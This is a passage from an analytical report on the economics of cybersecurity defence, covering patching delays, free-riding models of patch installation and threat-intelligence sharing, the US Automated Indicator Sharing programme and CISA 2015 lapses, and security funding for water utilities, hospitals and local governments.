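By these figures, defenders closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, up 59% from 216 million in 2024. They did not reduce their effort, but the number of instances to fix grew faster, by 78%. Teams still took a median of nine days after detection to close the instances they did close. The median for a full fix is much longer, probably because a flaw counts as fully fixed only when an organisation has dealt with every system that has it.

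The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). AI therefore cannot explain the decline, but it has added to the work since. The evidence supports lack of capacity much better than free-riding, because these organisations did more than before and still fell behind. Free-riders would have cut back because others were doing the work.

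Larger businesses are more likely to have a policy of applying security updates quickly. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 73% of large businesses had a policy of applying them within 14 days, compared with 56% of medium-sized businesses, 34% of all businesses and 20% of charities. Only 3% of the smallest businesses had someone in a specialist IT role looking after security. One large manufacturer told the researchers that its machines relied on old software that did not meet the government's basic security standard.

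Having an update policy does not guarantee prompt updates, and the survey did not measure how long updates took. Large organisations also have more systems to update and more people who must approve each change. In the Verizon data, most known exploited flaws were still unfixed after a week, regardless of how mature an organisation's security was. Those data cover organisations that use Qualys to track their flaws, so they probably include few small businesses such as print shops.

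Delay can also be reasonable. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate that by the end of 2025 attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year, and any update could break something. Among UK businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and for 95% of them it cost less than about £4,000. Many of these incidents were only phishing emails, but a small firm that has had this experience may see little reason to close for an afternoon to install an update.

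August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, explain why such choices can leave the group with too few patches installed. In their model, users differ in how much they value a program, and each decides whether to use it and install its patches. Installing a patch takes time and money. An unpatched user's risk grows with the number of other unpatched users, as it does when malware spreads from machine to machine. Each user ignores the danger their unpatched machine poses to others.

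This simplified example leaves out the decision whether to use the program. Suppose that users' possible losses are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that installing a patch costs 9, and that an unpatched user's chance of harm equals the share of users who are unpatched. In equilibrium, the 30% of users with less than 30 to lose don't install the patch, because a 30% chance of losing less than 30 is an expected loss of less than 9. The total cost to all users would be lowest if only 24% didn't install it. Users with between 9 and 30 to lose are free-riding, because they would install the patch if nobody else did.

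In the same example, faster exploits leave users worse off even though they respond as they should, by patching more. Suppose that attackers used to produce an exploit in time for only one patch in four. Because the average danger was lower, 60% of users did not install patches. Once attackers can exploit every flaw in time, that share falls to 30%. But the average cost per user, including both patching and losses, rises from 6.3 to 7.7, and the chance that an unpatched user suffers harm doubles from 15% to 30%.

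August and Tunca's result depends on attacks that spread between users. If attackers instead scan the internet and break into each unpatched system separately, one firm's update does little to protect another, so firms have much less opportunity to free-ride. The print shop then weighs its own risk of a breach against the cost of installing updates. It may still install too few, but only because it ignores the harm a breach would do to customers and partners.

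Organisations can also free-ride on installation by letting others install an update first and learning from them whether it works. If the bank and the hospital each expect the other to go first, both have a reason to wait. Waiting was fairly safe when exploits took weeks to appear. It is more dangerous now that an exploit is likely within days, so AI may weaken this form of free-riding.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* advises organisations to set a target for how quickly critical patches should reach every affected machine and to measure how far they fall short. It warns that careless updates can cause outages. The US government has accepted that its own agencies can't install every patch at once. Sistany describes a directive from June 2026 that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws but lets them leave the least dangerous until a system's next major upgrade.

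### Automatic updates and AI-written fixes

Even if AI makes flaws easier to find, the number left unfixed need not grow if AI also makes them easier to fix. *X.js* (2026) studied one family of flaws in software for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. It found that the share of published flaws with no recorded patch fell from 70% in the years up to 2018 to 44% in 2021 and 6% in 2026. In 2026, developers released 90% of the patches within the 30 days before publication, so most users could install a fix as soon as they heard about the flaw.

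AI can't explain much of the decline so far. The share had already fallen a long way before AI tools became good at this work, and *X.js* found patches attributed to AI for only 12 of the 245 flaws from 2026 whose patches it could measure. Developers may have used AI more often without recording it. The figures also cover only published flaws. Reports waiting in a maintainer's queue usually aren't public, so a backlog could be growing without affecting the 6%.

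Test results for AI-written fixes are more impressive. Sistany cites research systems that produced plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in standard tests, and a vendor's claim that developers accept 60% to 70% of the patches its tools suggest. A patch is "plausible" if it stops the known attack and passes the program's existing tests. The standard tests use flaws that people have already located and described, which makes the work easier. Sistany argues that writing the patch rarely takes the most effort. Developers also have to make sure that it doesn't break anything else, adapt it for older versions and schedule its release. But Sistany knows of no published breakdown of the effort involved, so the argument could be wrong.

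Mozilla's experience supports the optimists. Pesoli and colleagues report that it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after connecting an AI search to its existing systems for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. A well-staffed developer can evidently turn a large number of findings into fixes. Most open-source projects have neither Mozilla's staff nor its testing systems, though AI may help them build such systems.

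Automatic updates handle the second job, installing fixes. If a vendor updates its customers' software remotely, the print shop doesn't need to read announcements or employ anyone to install patches. With cloud software, the vendor installs the fix once on its own servers for every customer. In the simplified version of August and Tunca's model, cutting the cost of installation from 9 to 1 reduces the share of unpatched users from 30% to 10% and the average cost per user from 7.7 to about 1. That saving is much larger than users could get by choosing the best level of patching at the old installation cost. Making updates easy may therefore do more good than persuading users to stop free-riding.

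Small organisations can also pay someone else to do the work. In the UK survey, 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium-sized ones had an outside security provider. Only 44% of the smallest businesses had one, up from 39% a year earlier. A construction firm said its provider looked for vulnerabilities and fixed them.

Automatic updates can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. A vendor can limit the damage by updating a few customers first, but the others then stay exposed for longer. A water utility may also have good reason to refuse automatic updates on its pump controllers, because an unexpected restart could interrupt supply. Abbasi argues that only automated repair can keep up with the growing number of flaws, and the Verizon data give this some support,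 though Qualys sells such tools. Automation will probably help most with standard office and cloud software, and least with the old and specialised systems that the utility and the manufacturer find hardest to update by hand.

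## Sharing threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information that tells defenders what to look for, and it may let a hospital block an attack even if it has not yet installed a fix. Much of it consists of indicators, such as the internet addresses attackers use, the names of their fake websites and digital fingerprints of their malicious files. If a bank finds an intruder's address in its records and shares it, the hospital can block that address before the intruder arrives.

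Most sharing takes place in closed groups. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, which usually serve one industry each. A centre can exclude non-members by requiring a login, which makes its feed a club good. But a member that contributes nothing can still block the same addresses as one that contributes a great deal.

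Contributing takes work and carries risks. Staff have to extract the indicators, remove personal data and convert the rest to a format that other members' software can read. The contributor may also lose customers if word of a breach gets out, be sued over the data it disclosed, or help a competitor. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a security firm, NGSS, that cut ties with the US reporting centre CERT in 2003. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed the firm's reports of flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors.

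### When shared information replaces spending

The standard model of free-riding on shared information comes from Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. Two firms each decide how much to spend on security, and each passes on a share θ of what its spending teaches it. In the simplest version, a firm that receives this information is as well protected as if it had spent θ times its partner's budget itself. If the firms would spend x₁* and x₂* alone, firm 1 spends

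x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*)/(1 − θ₁θ₂)

when they share, and firm 2's spending has the same form.

Suppose a breach would cost the hospital or the bank 10, and a firm with z units of protection suffers one with probability exp(−z). Each unit costs 1. Without sharing, each firm would buy 2.30 units and accept a 10% chance of a breach, for a total expected cost of 3.30. If each passes on half of what it learns, each buys 1.54 units and gets the equivalent of another 0.77 from its partner's information. The chance of a breach is still 10%, but each firm's total expected cost falls to 2.54.

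The two firms would do slightly better by spending more. If each spent 1.81 units, the chance of a breach would be 6.7% and the cost 2.47. Neither spends that much because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. The loss from this kind of free-riding is small here, as in several earlier examples.

The loss is larger if the firms can choose whether to share. Each cell gives the hospital's expected cost, then the bank's, assuming each firm sees what the other shares before setting its budget.

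| | Bank shares half | Bank shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital shares half** | 2.54, 2.54 | 3.30, 2.15 |
| **Hospital shares nothing** | 2.15, 3.30 | 3.30, 3.30 |

The bank gains by keeping its information to itself, even if sharing is free. Without the bank's help, the hospital has to buy 2.30 units instead of 1.54, and the bank receives half of what the hospital learns from this larger budget. The hospital has the same incentive, so Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither shares. A firm whose partner shares nothing is in fact indifferent, because it pays 3.30 however much it shares, but even a tiny cost of sharing would lead it to share nothing.

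This result assumes that the firms choose only once whether to share. Members of a sharing centre deal with one another for years, and a hospital that noticed the bank wasn't sharing could stop too, which would raise the bank's cost from 2.15 to 3.30. This threat works best in a group small enough for members to see who contributes, because nobody may notice a free-rider among hundreds.

Sharing can also change how safe the firms are. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm's own spending x and the information y it receives reduce risk separately, so the chance of a breach is 1/[(x + 1)(y + 1)]. If a breach would cost 100, a firm that receives no information spends 9 and has a 10% chance of being breached. A firm that receives y = 3 spends only 4, but its chance of a breach falls to 5%. With a third formula, the firm cuts its spending so much that its risk rises slightly, from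 0.185% to 0.194%, but its total costs still fall because it saves more on security than it adds in expected breach losses. A fall in members' security budgets after they join a centre therefore does not by itself show that the centre has made them less secure.

Gordon and colleagues suggest a payment scheme to restore the incentive to share. The centre would charge each member for the other members' losses and pay that member a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses should be if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each member would then have reason to minimise the whole group's costs, and the charges and subsidies would balance on average. But the centre would have to measure every member's losses, which firms already hesitate to reveal.

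### When sharing encourages spending

Gal-Or and Ghose reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two competing firms each choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers prefer a firm with better security and have more confidence in one that receives useful information from its rival. But a firm that shares information risks a leak that would drive away some of its customers.

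A firm might seem to have no reason to reassure its rival's customers. But the rival can then raise its price, and this lets the first firm raise its own. A simplified version of the model shows how much a firm shares. If the cost of leaks is λ times the square of the share disclosed, the best share is

s = b₂dt/(4b₁λ)

where t is the firm's investment in security, b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly its sales respond to its own price and its rival's, and d is the strength of the effect on the rival's customers. With b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.5, d = 0.8 and λ = 1, a firm that invests 4 discloses 40% of its information, and one that invests 8 discloses 80%. More investment leads to more sharing because the firm has more to tell.

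Gal-Or and Ghose find that when one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both, as long as a rival's investment doesn't take away too many of a firm's customers. They also find that larger firms and firms in more competitive industries share more.

The two models differ in whether they assume that security affects sales. In Gordon and colleagues' model it does not, and a partner's information only replaces some of the firm's own spending. Gal-Or and Ghose give the effect on demand as the main reason their result differs. If customers did not respond to what a firm learned from its rival, d would be zero and no firm would share.

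Their model probably suits companies that sell security, since customers judge those companies by what they know about attackers. In the model, the water utility has no reason to share because it has no rival whose price matters to it, so b₂ and s are both zero. A public hospital is in much the same position. Such defenders are more like Gordon and colleagues' firms, although they may share out of concern for the public.

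Shared information could also encourage spending even without any effect on customers. Gordon and colleagues point out that firms would spend more if the information they received made their own spending more productive, but they consider this unrealistic. AI monitoring may be an exception, because a list of attackers' addresses is useless to a hospital that can't search its network for them. If monitoring costs 60 and prevents losses of 50 on its own but 80 with a good feed from the centre, the hospital will buy it only after joining.

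### Many surfaces and shared signals

Threat intelligence may matter more as organisations acquire more systems to defend. Bono models a defender with N attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The defender has a limited capacity to process warning signs, which it must spread over all of them. The model compares how much an extra unit of AI raises the attacker's chances with how much a unit lowers them when the defender buys it. Before either side has invested in AI, this ratio is

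R₀ = αN^ρ/(δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)])

The attacker's AI has strength α, the defender's has strength δ₀, and s is the defender's capacity to process signals. The parameter γ measures how much signals from one surface help detection on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The parameter ρ is 1 if the surfaces must divide a fixed processing capacity, and 0 if capacity grows in proportion to the number of surfaces. An extra unit of AI does more for the defender if R₀ is below 1 and more for the attacker if R₀ is above 1.

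The table sets α to 1 and δ₀s to 4.

| Surfaces | Fixed capacity, γ = 0 | Fixed capacity, γ = 0.1 | Fixed capacity, γ = 1 | Growing capacity, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The number of surfaces makes no difference if signals inform one another fully. If they don't inform one another at all and capacity is fixed, adding surfaces spreads defence so thinly that the chance of a breach on each one approaches what it would be with no AI defence. Even a weak connection (γ = 0.1) helps a great deal, keeping the ratio at or below 2.5 however many surfaces there are.

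The last column shows a limit to this conclusion. According to Bono, capacity is usually fixed because analysts' attention is limited. If AI tools can investigate alerts at little cost, capacity can grow with the number of surfaces, and defence no longer thins out even when signals stay separate. Linking signals would still help, but it would matter less.

AI may also make attacks easier for defenders to link. An AI system that runs a complicated attack through email, laptops and cloud accounts leaves related traces on all three. Bono argues that a defender who can link these traces may push the attacker back to simpler, weaker methods. But an intelligence agency that badly wants one target would probably change its methods and keep trying.

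A bank can link signals from its own systems, but it needs other organisations' signals to see that the same attacker is attacking organisations across a whole industry. Bono argues that defenders spend too little on linking signals across organisations, based on ordinary public-good reasoning and an analogy with his results for a single defender. He also argues, based on displacement, that they spend too much on private defence. He derives neither claim from a model with many defenders. His model also takes γ as given and includes no cost of raising it, so it cannot show how much more defenders should spend on sharing.

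### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best-documented test of voluntary sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US government started in 2016. Participants' computers exchange threat indicators through this free service, run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives figures on the program.

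| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended mainly on two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators left. According to FedScoop, CISA attributed the departure to the agency's unspecified security concerns about moving data into the system. Volume recovered in 2024 because one private security platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been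 about 1.5 million.

The total-effort model predicts this pattern of a few large contributors and many small ones, since those with the most to gain relative to their costs contribute most of the effort. But the platform passes on data from its own customers, so each additional indicator probably costs it almost nothing. Its large share could reflect its low costs more than how much it has to gain.

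More indicators do not necessarily mean more protection. For an earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), the inspector general's staff interviewed eight participants, who generally found that most indicators came with too little context to act on. An address on a list is of limited use if nobody explains why it is dangerous or whether attackers still use it. Some indicators also flagged harmless addresses. Such careless contributions can do harm, because a member that blocks a harmless address may cut off its own customers or suppliers.

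CISA added a score in 2022 to help participants filter out doubtful indicators. In the later audit, ten participants, all private organisations, said they found the service useful. But the auditors had approached 135, and organisations that like a service may be more willing to answer questions about it.

CISA also had trouble supporting the service. It lost two contract staff in 2021 for lack of money, and the later audit found that it had not done enough to recruit participants. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. That figure overstates the cost per user, because many organisations, possibly including some former participants, receive the indicators indirectly through sharing centres or commercial products.

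### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Automated Indicator Sharing grew out of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before the Act, organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The Act protects companies from liability when they share indicators under its procedures. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

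Congress set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse during that autumn's government shutdown, and then revived it for short periods. By December 2025 the expiry date was 30 January 2026 (IC OIG, *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, 2025), and a later extension ran to the end of September 2026. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reported that a stopgap funding bill would move the date to 11 December 2026. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses in total. In early December 2026 the Act is in force but due to expire within days.

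Companies want longer-lasting liability protection. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to extend it. They hope to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The main obstacle is a demand that has little to do with security. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

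Repeated short extensions may discourage sharing even while the Act is in force. The Act continues to protect what a company shared before an expiry date, so a single disclosure is safe. But a company needs several years of use to justify building an automated connection. If the connection costs $60,000 and brings the company $20,000 a year in better information, it takes three years to pay for itself. If the company's lawyer can promise that new sharing will be protected for only three months, the company has good reason to wait.

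### Overlap between feeds and who contributes

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared indicators from two leading commercial providers of threat intelligence. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both providers tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%, depending on the type of indicator. If most of these indicators were sound, a defender with one feed was missing a great deal, and pooling feeds would add much more information than it duplicated. This would support Bono's case for linking signals across organisations. It would also weaken the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, because information that a firm could not have found itself is a poor substitute for its own work. Low overlap could also mean that both feeds contained many indicators of little value.

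The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, tried to share intelligence on a much larger scale. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected what existing industry sources already offered. Many addresses that members submitted never reached its public blocklist, because an automated check rejected anything that established security tools did not already flag as dangerous. This kept false alarms rare but also screened out new information. Only about a quarter of the few COVID-19-related addresses on the list were already in existing systems when the coalition added them, compared with 58% of the list as a whole. Volunteers could therefore contribute new intelligence, but a large membership did not by itself produce much of it.

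Somebody also has to pay for the centre that collects and checks contributions. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves US state and local governments, had about 18,000 members when federal funding made membership free. That funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging members.

Charging every member the same fee can close a threat-sharing centre that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a centre costs $1 million a year, and 200 large members value it at $4,000 each and 800 small ones at $500. Its total value is $1.2 million, so it should continue. If it charges all 1,000 members $1,000, the small ones leave. The large ones would then have to pay $5,000 each, more than the centre is worth to them, so it closes. Charging large members $3,500 and small ones $375 would cover the cost and keep everyone. The small members that leave are not free-riding,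 since they no longer receive the service. When they leave, the others also lose whatever they would have reported, which matters most if attackers try their methods on small towns first.

### Why so few contribute

Fear of liability cannot explain the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing, because the same legal protection was in force while participation rose and then fell. Liability may still matter to companies, since they lobby hard for the protection. They seem to want it before they will share, but it does not seem to be enough to make them share.

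Free-riding is also a poor explanation for why organisations left. The service is free, so a free-rider would stay, read everything and contribute nothing. Leaving makes more sense if the indicators are not worth the staff time to sort them, or if organisations can get the same indicators elsewhere. CISA made a similar judgement about classified indicators. In December 2023 it shut down the systems it used to share them, and it shared none in 2024, because the results did not justify the cost.

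The events of 2022 offer a rough test of whether the remaining participants had been free-riding, since free-riders contribute more when others stop. When the largest contributor withdrew its 9 million indicators, the annual total fell by 9.1 million, so the other participants apparently did not fill the gap. The test mainly concerns federal agencies, because only they could read the collection that held most of the lost indicators. The agencies may also not have missed the data enough to replace it, which would be another sign that it was not very useful.

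Many of those who stayed lacked the means to contribute. DHS OIG reported in 2022 that smaller agencies and companies had no staff for the work. They could email a written report but could not easily convert it into the format the service required. CISA officials said in the later audit that some agencies did not want to spend resources preparing their data for outsiders, and that others did not think they had anything unique to offer. Of these two reasons, only the first is compatible with free-riding.

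There is probably also a coordination failure. A feed with few good contributors is worth little, so few organisations join and the feed stays poor. Suppose taking part costs an organisation 10 in staff time, and each other member's data is worth 0.2 to it, but only if it takes part. It will then join if it expects more than 50 others to take part, and stay out if it expects fewer. Everyone joining and no one joining are therefore both equilibria. A large contributor such as the 2024 platform can help by making the feed worth joining before other members arrive.

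The evidence suggests that members leave sharing programmes mainly because they get little use from them, and that lack of staff is a common reason for not contributing. Free-riding may well explain some of the failure to contribute. To show that, a study would have to find members who could contribute something useful at a reasonable cost but held back because others were already contributing.

### AI and the cost of contributing

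AI could remove much of the clerical work. A language model can convert an emailed report into the required format, flag personal data and suggest which industries should see the result. Those suggestions would also help recipients, since CISA officials reported that participants had more trouble finding the indicators relevant to their sector than handling the volume.

Suppose a report takes an analyst two hours, which costs the contributor $120. The report is worth $20 to the contributor, because it makes the contributor's partners safer, and $5 to each of 100 other members. The group would gain $400 overall, but the contributor would lose $100 and so does not write it. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $10, the contributor shares the report without a subsidy. If a lawyer must also review it for $200, the contributor still does not write it, although the group would gain $310. AI therefore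 helps most where staff time is the obstacle, and much less where the obstacle is legal risk or embarrassment.

Cheaper contributions can also make a feed worse, as AI-written reports did for bug bounties. If each of 100 members spends $2 checking a worthless report that cost $1 to produce, the group loses $201. The coalition's automated check prevented this by rejecting anything other tools did not recognise, but that also discarded new information. A centre that uses AI to increase contributions therefore needs a way to test unfamiliar indicators before it sends them to everyone. One test at the centre can replace a hundred separate ones, but no single member has much reason to pay for it.

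## Paying for security in water, health care and local government

Many water utilities, hospitals and local governments have weak defences, and the public bears much of the harm when someone breaks in. These organisations may be leaving protection to others or ignoring other people's losses, but their weak defences could also have another cause. One way to check is to ask whether they would buy more protection if they had to bear every loss themselves.

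Suppose monitoring would cost the water utility 60 a year and cut its yearly chance of a breach by 8 percentage points. A breach would cost the utility 250 and its customers, including the hospital, another 1,000. Monitoring is then worth 20 a year to the utility and 80 to its customers. The utility doesn't buy it because it counts only its own 20. If it bore the whole loss from a breach, monitoring would be worth 100 to it, and it would pay the 60.

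Some utilities lack the money or staff for monitoring, or have a manager who doubts that it works. They would go without it even if they bore every loss from an attack. Free-riding can't be the cause, because a utility that bore every loss would count everything its spending achieves. A utility that would buy monitoring if it bore every loss may not be free-riding either, since others' spending may do nothing to protect it.

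### Water

About 49,500 American water systems supply homes year-round. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that these small systems supply only 7% of the customers. Each small system therefore serves roughly 570 people on average. If basic monitoring cost $20,000 a year, a system of that size would have to charge about $35 per person. A system serving 50,000 people could spend ten times as much for $4 per person.

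The people who pay for security through their water bills also drink the water, and their town often owns the utility. Much of the harm from a breach therefore falls on people who would pay to prevent it if they knew about the risk. Some of the harm spreads further, because hospitals and power plants also depend on water, as Hinchman (2026) told Congress in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

Hostile states that attack one town's water system may be trying to harm the whole country. In late July 2026, attackers struck water systems in at least seven states. Several Minnesota towns reported problems within three days, and Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Former US officials suspected Iran was responsible. Attackers favour local water plants because they are easy to break into and disrupting them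 causes panic, according to Fortune (2026). If that panic puts pressure on national policy, the harm extends beyond Maple Plain, and its residents have no reason to pay the full cost of preventing it.

These attacks followed earlier ones of the same kind. In 2023 an Iran-affiliated group broke into a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to stop pumping at one station and run it by hand. In 2025 Canada's cyber security agency reported that intruders had changed the water pressure at a local facility. US agencies warned in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting equipment that many water systems use. Intruders can try a default password without AI, but AI can make it easier to search for thousands of systems that still have one.

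A water utility can hardly free-ride on another's protection. The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems generally do not connect to one another as electricity grids do, so an attack disrupts only one community's supply. A town whose neighbour buys monitoring still needs its own. Utilities could free-ride by leaving others to find flaws in the pump controllers they all use, but that would not explain why some neglect precautions that only they can take.

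The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reported that more than 70% of the water systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic rules on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had kept default passwords, shared one login among all staff or left former employees with access. The 70% figure measures compliance with planning rules, not how many systems an attacker could enter. It also excludes systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, because the rules don't apply to them.

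The EPA Office of Inspector General looked for technical weaknesses at 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. Its *Management Implication Report* (2024) identifies critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9%), which supply about 26.6 million people. Large utilities can spread the cost of security over many customers, so lack of money is a less convincing excuse for them.

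Lack of money cannot explain why a utility keeps a default password, since changing one costs nothing. EPA (2026) reported finding weaknesses at 277 systems in 2025 and helping to fix them, and described many of the remedies as "free or low-cost". But somebody still has to know the weakness exists and find the time to fix it.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a two-year pilot that offered utilities free training on passwords, updates and phishing, with a personal coach. The organisers hoped for up to 200 utilities. They telephoned more than 1,100, but only a handful started as a result. In total 72 began the course, most of them through industry associations, and 43 finished. Participants often took much longer than the planned six weeks, and one said they were "the only employee".

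When the organisers asked participants what might stop them acting on the training, 26 mentioned a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of funds and 13 a lack of guidance. These answers fit a lack of means better than free-riding, because a utility that drops out gains nothing from another utility's training. But the utilities that ignored the calls gave no reasons, and some may not have cared. Large utilities also finished the training no more often than small ones, though they should have if money had been the main obstacle.

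Federal grants go mostly to those larger systems. In August 2025 the EPA announced more than $9 million for systems serving at least 10,000 people, and in a later round it offered $11.75 million for ten projects. Both sums also cover protection against extreme weather. Congress has authorised cybersecurity assistance for systems of all sizes but, according to the Congressional Research Service, has not specified any money for it. Funding large systems protects more people per dollar but does little for utilities with one employee.

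The federal government has also failed to make utilities do more. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems' control equipment during the inspections they already made every three years. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, backed by two water industry associations. They argued that the EPA had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers, and the EPA withdrew the rule in October. The agency has since told Congress's auditors that it lacks the authority to close some of the gaps, including that small systems and wastewater plants do not have to assess their cyber risks.

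The two associations' opposition to the 2023 rule is weak evidence that utilities want to avoid paying for security. Several water associations now support an independent body that would set cybersecurity standards under EPA oversight. The National Rural Water Association, one of the two, also helps run a free monitoring service for small utilities. Its members may have objected to an unfunded requirement more than to security itself.

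### Health care

In health care, a breach at one company stopped payments across the United States. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between insurers and health care providers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and later estimated that the attackers had taken data on about 190 million people.

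The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024. Hospitals and doctors had to keep paying staff while insurers' payments did not arrive. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. More than half of the practices that answered an American Medical Association survey said owners had used their own money to cover expenses.

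Nobody has measured the total loss to providers. First Health Advisory, a consultancy, estimated early in the outage that it was costing them more than $100 million a day. A month at that rate would come to $3 billion, about as much as UnitedHealth lost that year. But much of this money was delayed rather than lost. A hospital that borrows $10 million at 8% a year to cover a three-month delay pays $200,000 in interest. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, advanced more than $3 billion.

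UnitedHealth's own potential losses were enough to justify better protection for the portal. Suppose a second proof of identity would have cost $1 million a year. With $3.1 billion of its own at stake, the company should have bought this protection if doing so cut the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.03 percentage points. Counting another $3 billion in losses to providers would have lowered the threshold to 0.016 percentage points. The measure would almost certainly have met both thresholds. UnitedHealth had acquired Change in 2022 and was still modernising its systems, so poor organisation is a better explanation than free-riding, as it was at Equifax.

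Spillovers matter more for precautions that mainly help others. For example, a standby system could have kept claims moving during the outage. Suppose it costs $25 million a year, the chance of an attack is 1% a year, and in an attack it would save UnitedHealth $1 billion and providers $3 billion. It is then worth $10 million a year to UnitedHealth but $40 million to everyone together, so the company wouldn't build it. Hospitals couldn't have protected Change's network, though a hospital with a second company ready to process its claims would have suffered less.

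Many rural hospitals have a different problem, a lack of money. The consultancy Chartis reported in early 2025 that 46% of rural hospitals were losing money on their operations. St. Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in 2023, partly because a ransomware attack two years earlier had stopped it from sending bills for months. If a hospital that could close after an attack still buys little protection, free-riding is an unlikely reason, because it cannot rely on a distant hospital's security team to watch its network and has its own survival at stake.

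A poor defender may also have less reason to buy protection, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a $400,000 project would cut a hospital's chance of a breach by 5 percentage points, and a breach would do $20 million of harm, mostly to patients. The project would prevent $1 million of expected harm. But if the hospital would go bankrupt after losing $3 million, it expects to save only $150,000. Making it legally responsible for the full $20 million wouldn't increase that saving, since it could not pay.

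The Biden administration proposed in 2024 to spend $800 million on basic protections at about 2,000 hospitals with few resources, or about $400,000 each, but Congress did not provide the money. That year Microsoft and Google offered rural hospitals free or discounted security products, and by March 2025 more than 550 hospitals had joined Microsoft's programme, a much better response than the water training received. Many hospitals evidently wanted protection when the price fell, although joining doesn't guarantee that a hospital has anyone to run the tools. Protecting one hospital also helps neighbouring emergency departments, which receive extra patients when it is attacked, but hospitals would be unlikely to pay for that benefit.

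### Local government

Local taxpayers normally pay to protect a town's systems, and residents suffer if the town can't send bills or answer emergency calls. The main federal contribution has been the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80% of their grants to local governments. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so an equal split of that 80% would have given each about $2,200 a year.

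The states and towns had to pay a growing share of each project. The last column shows what this meant for a town with $10,000 of its own to contribute.

| Fiscal year | Federal money | State or local share | Largest project the town could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| 2023 | $400 million | 20% | $50,000 |
| 2024 | $300 million | 30% | $33,000 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 40% | $25,000 |

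*Groups of states that applied together paid 10 percentage points less. A state could pay the share on a town's behalf, and the government could waive it in cases of hardship.*

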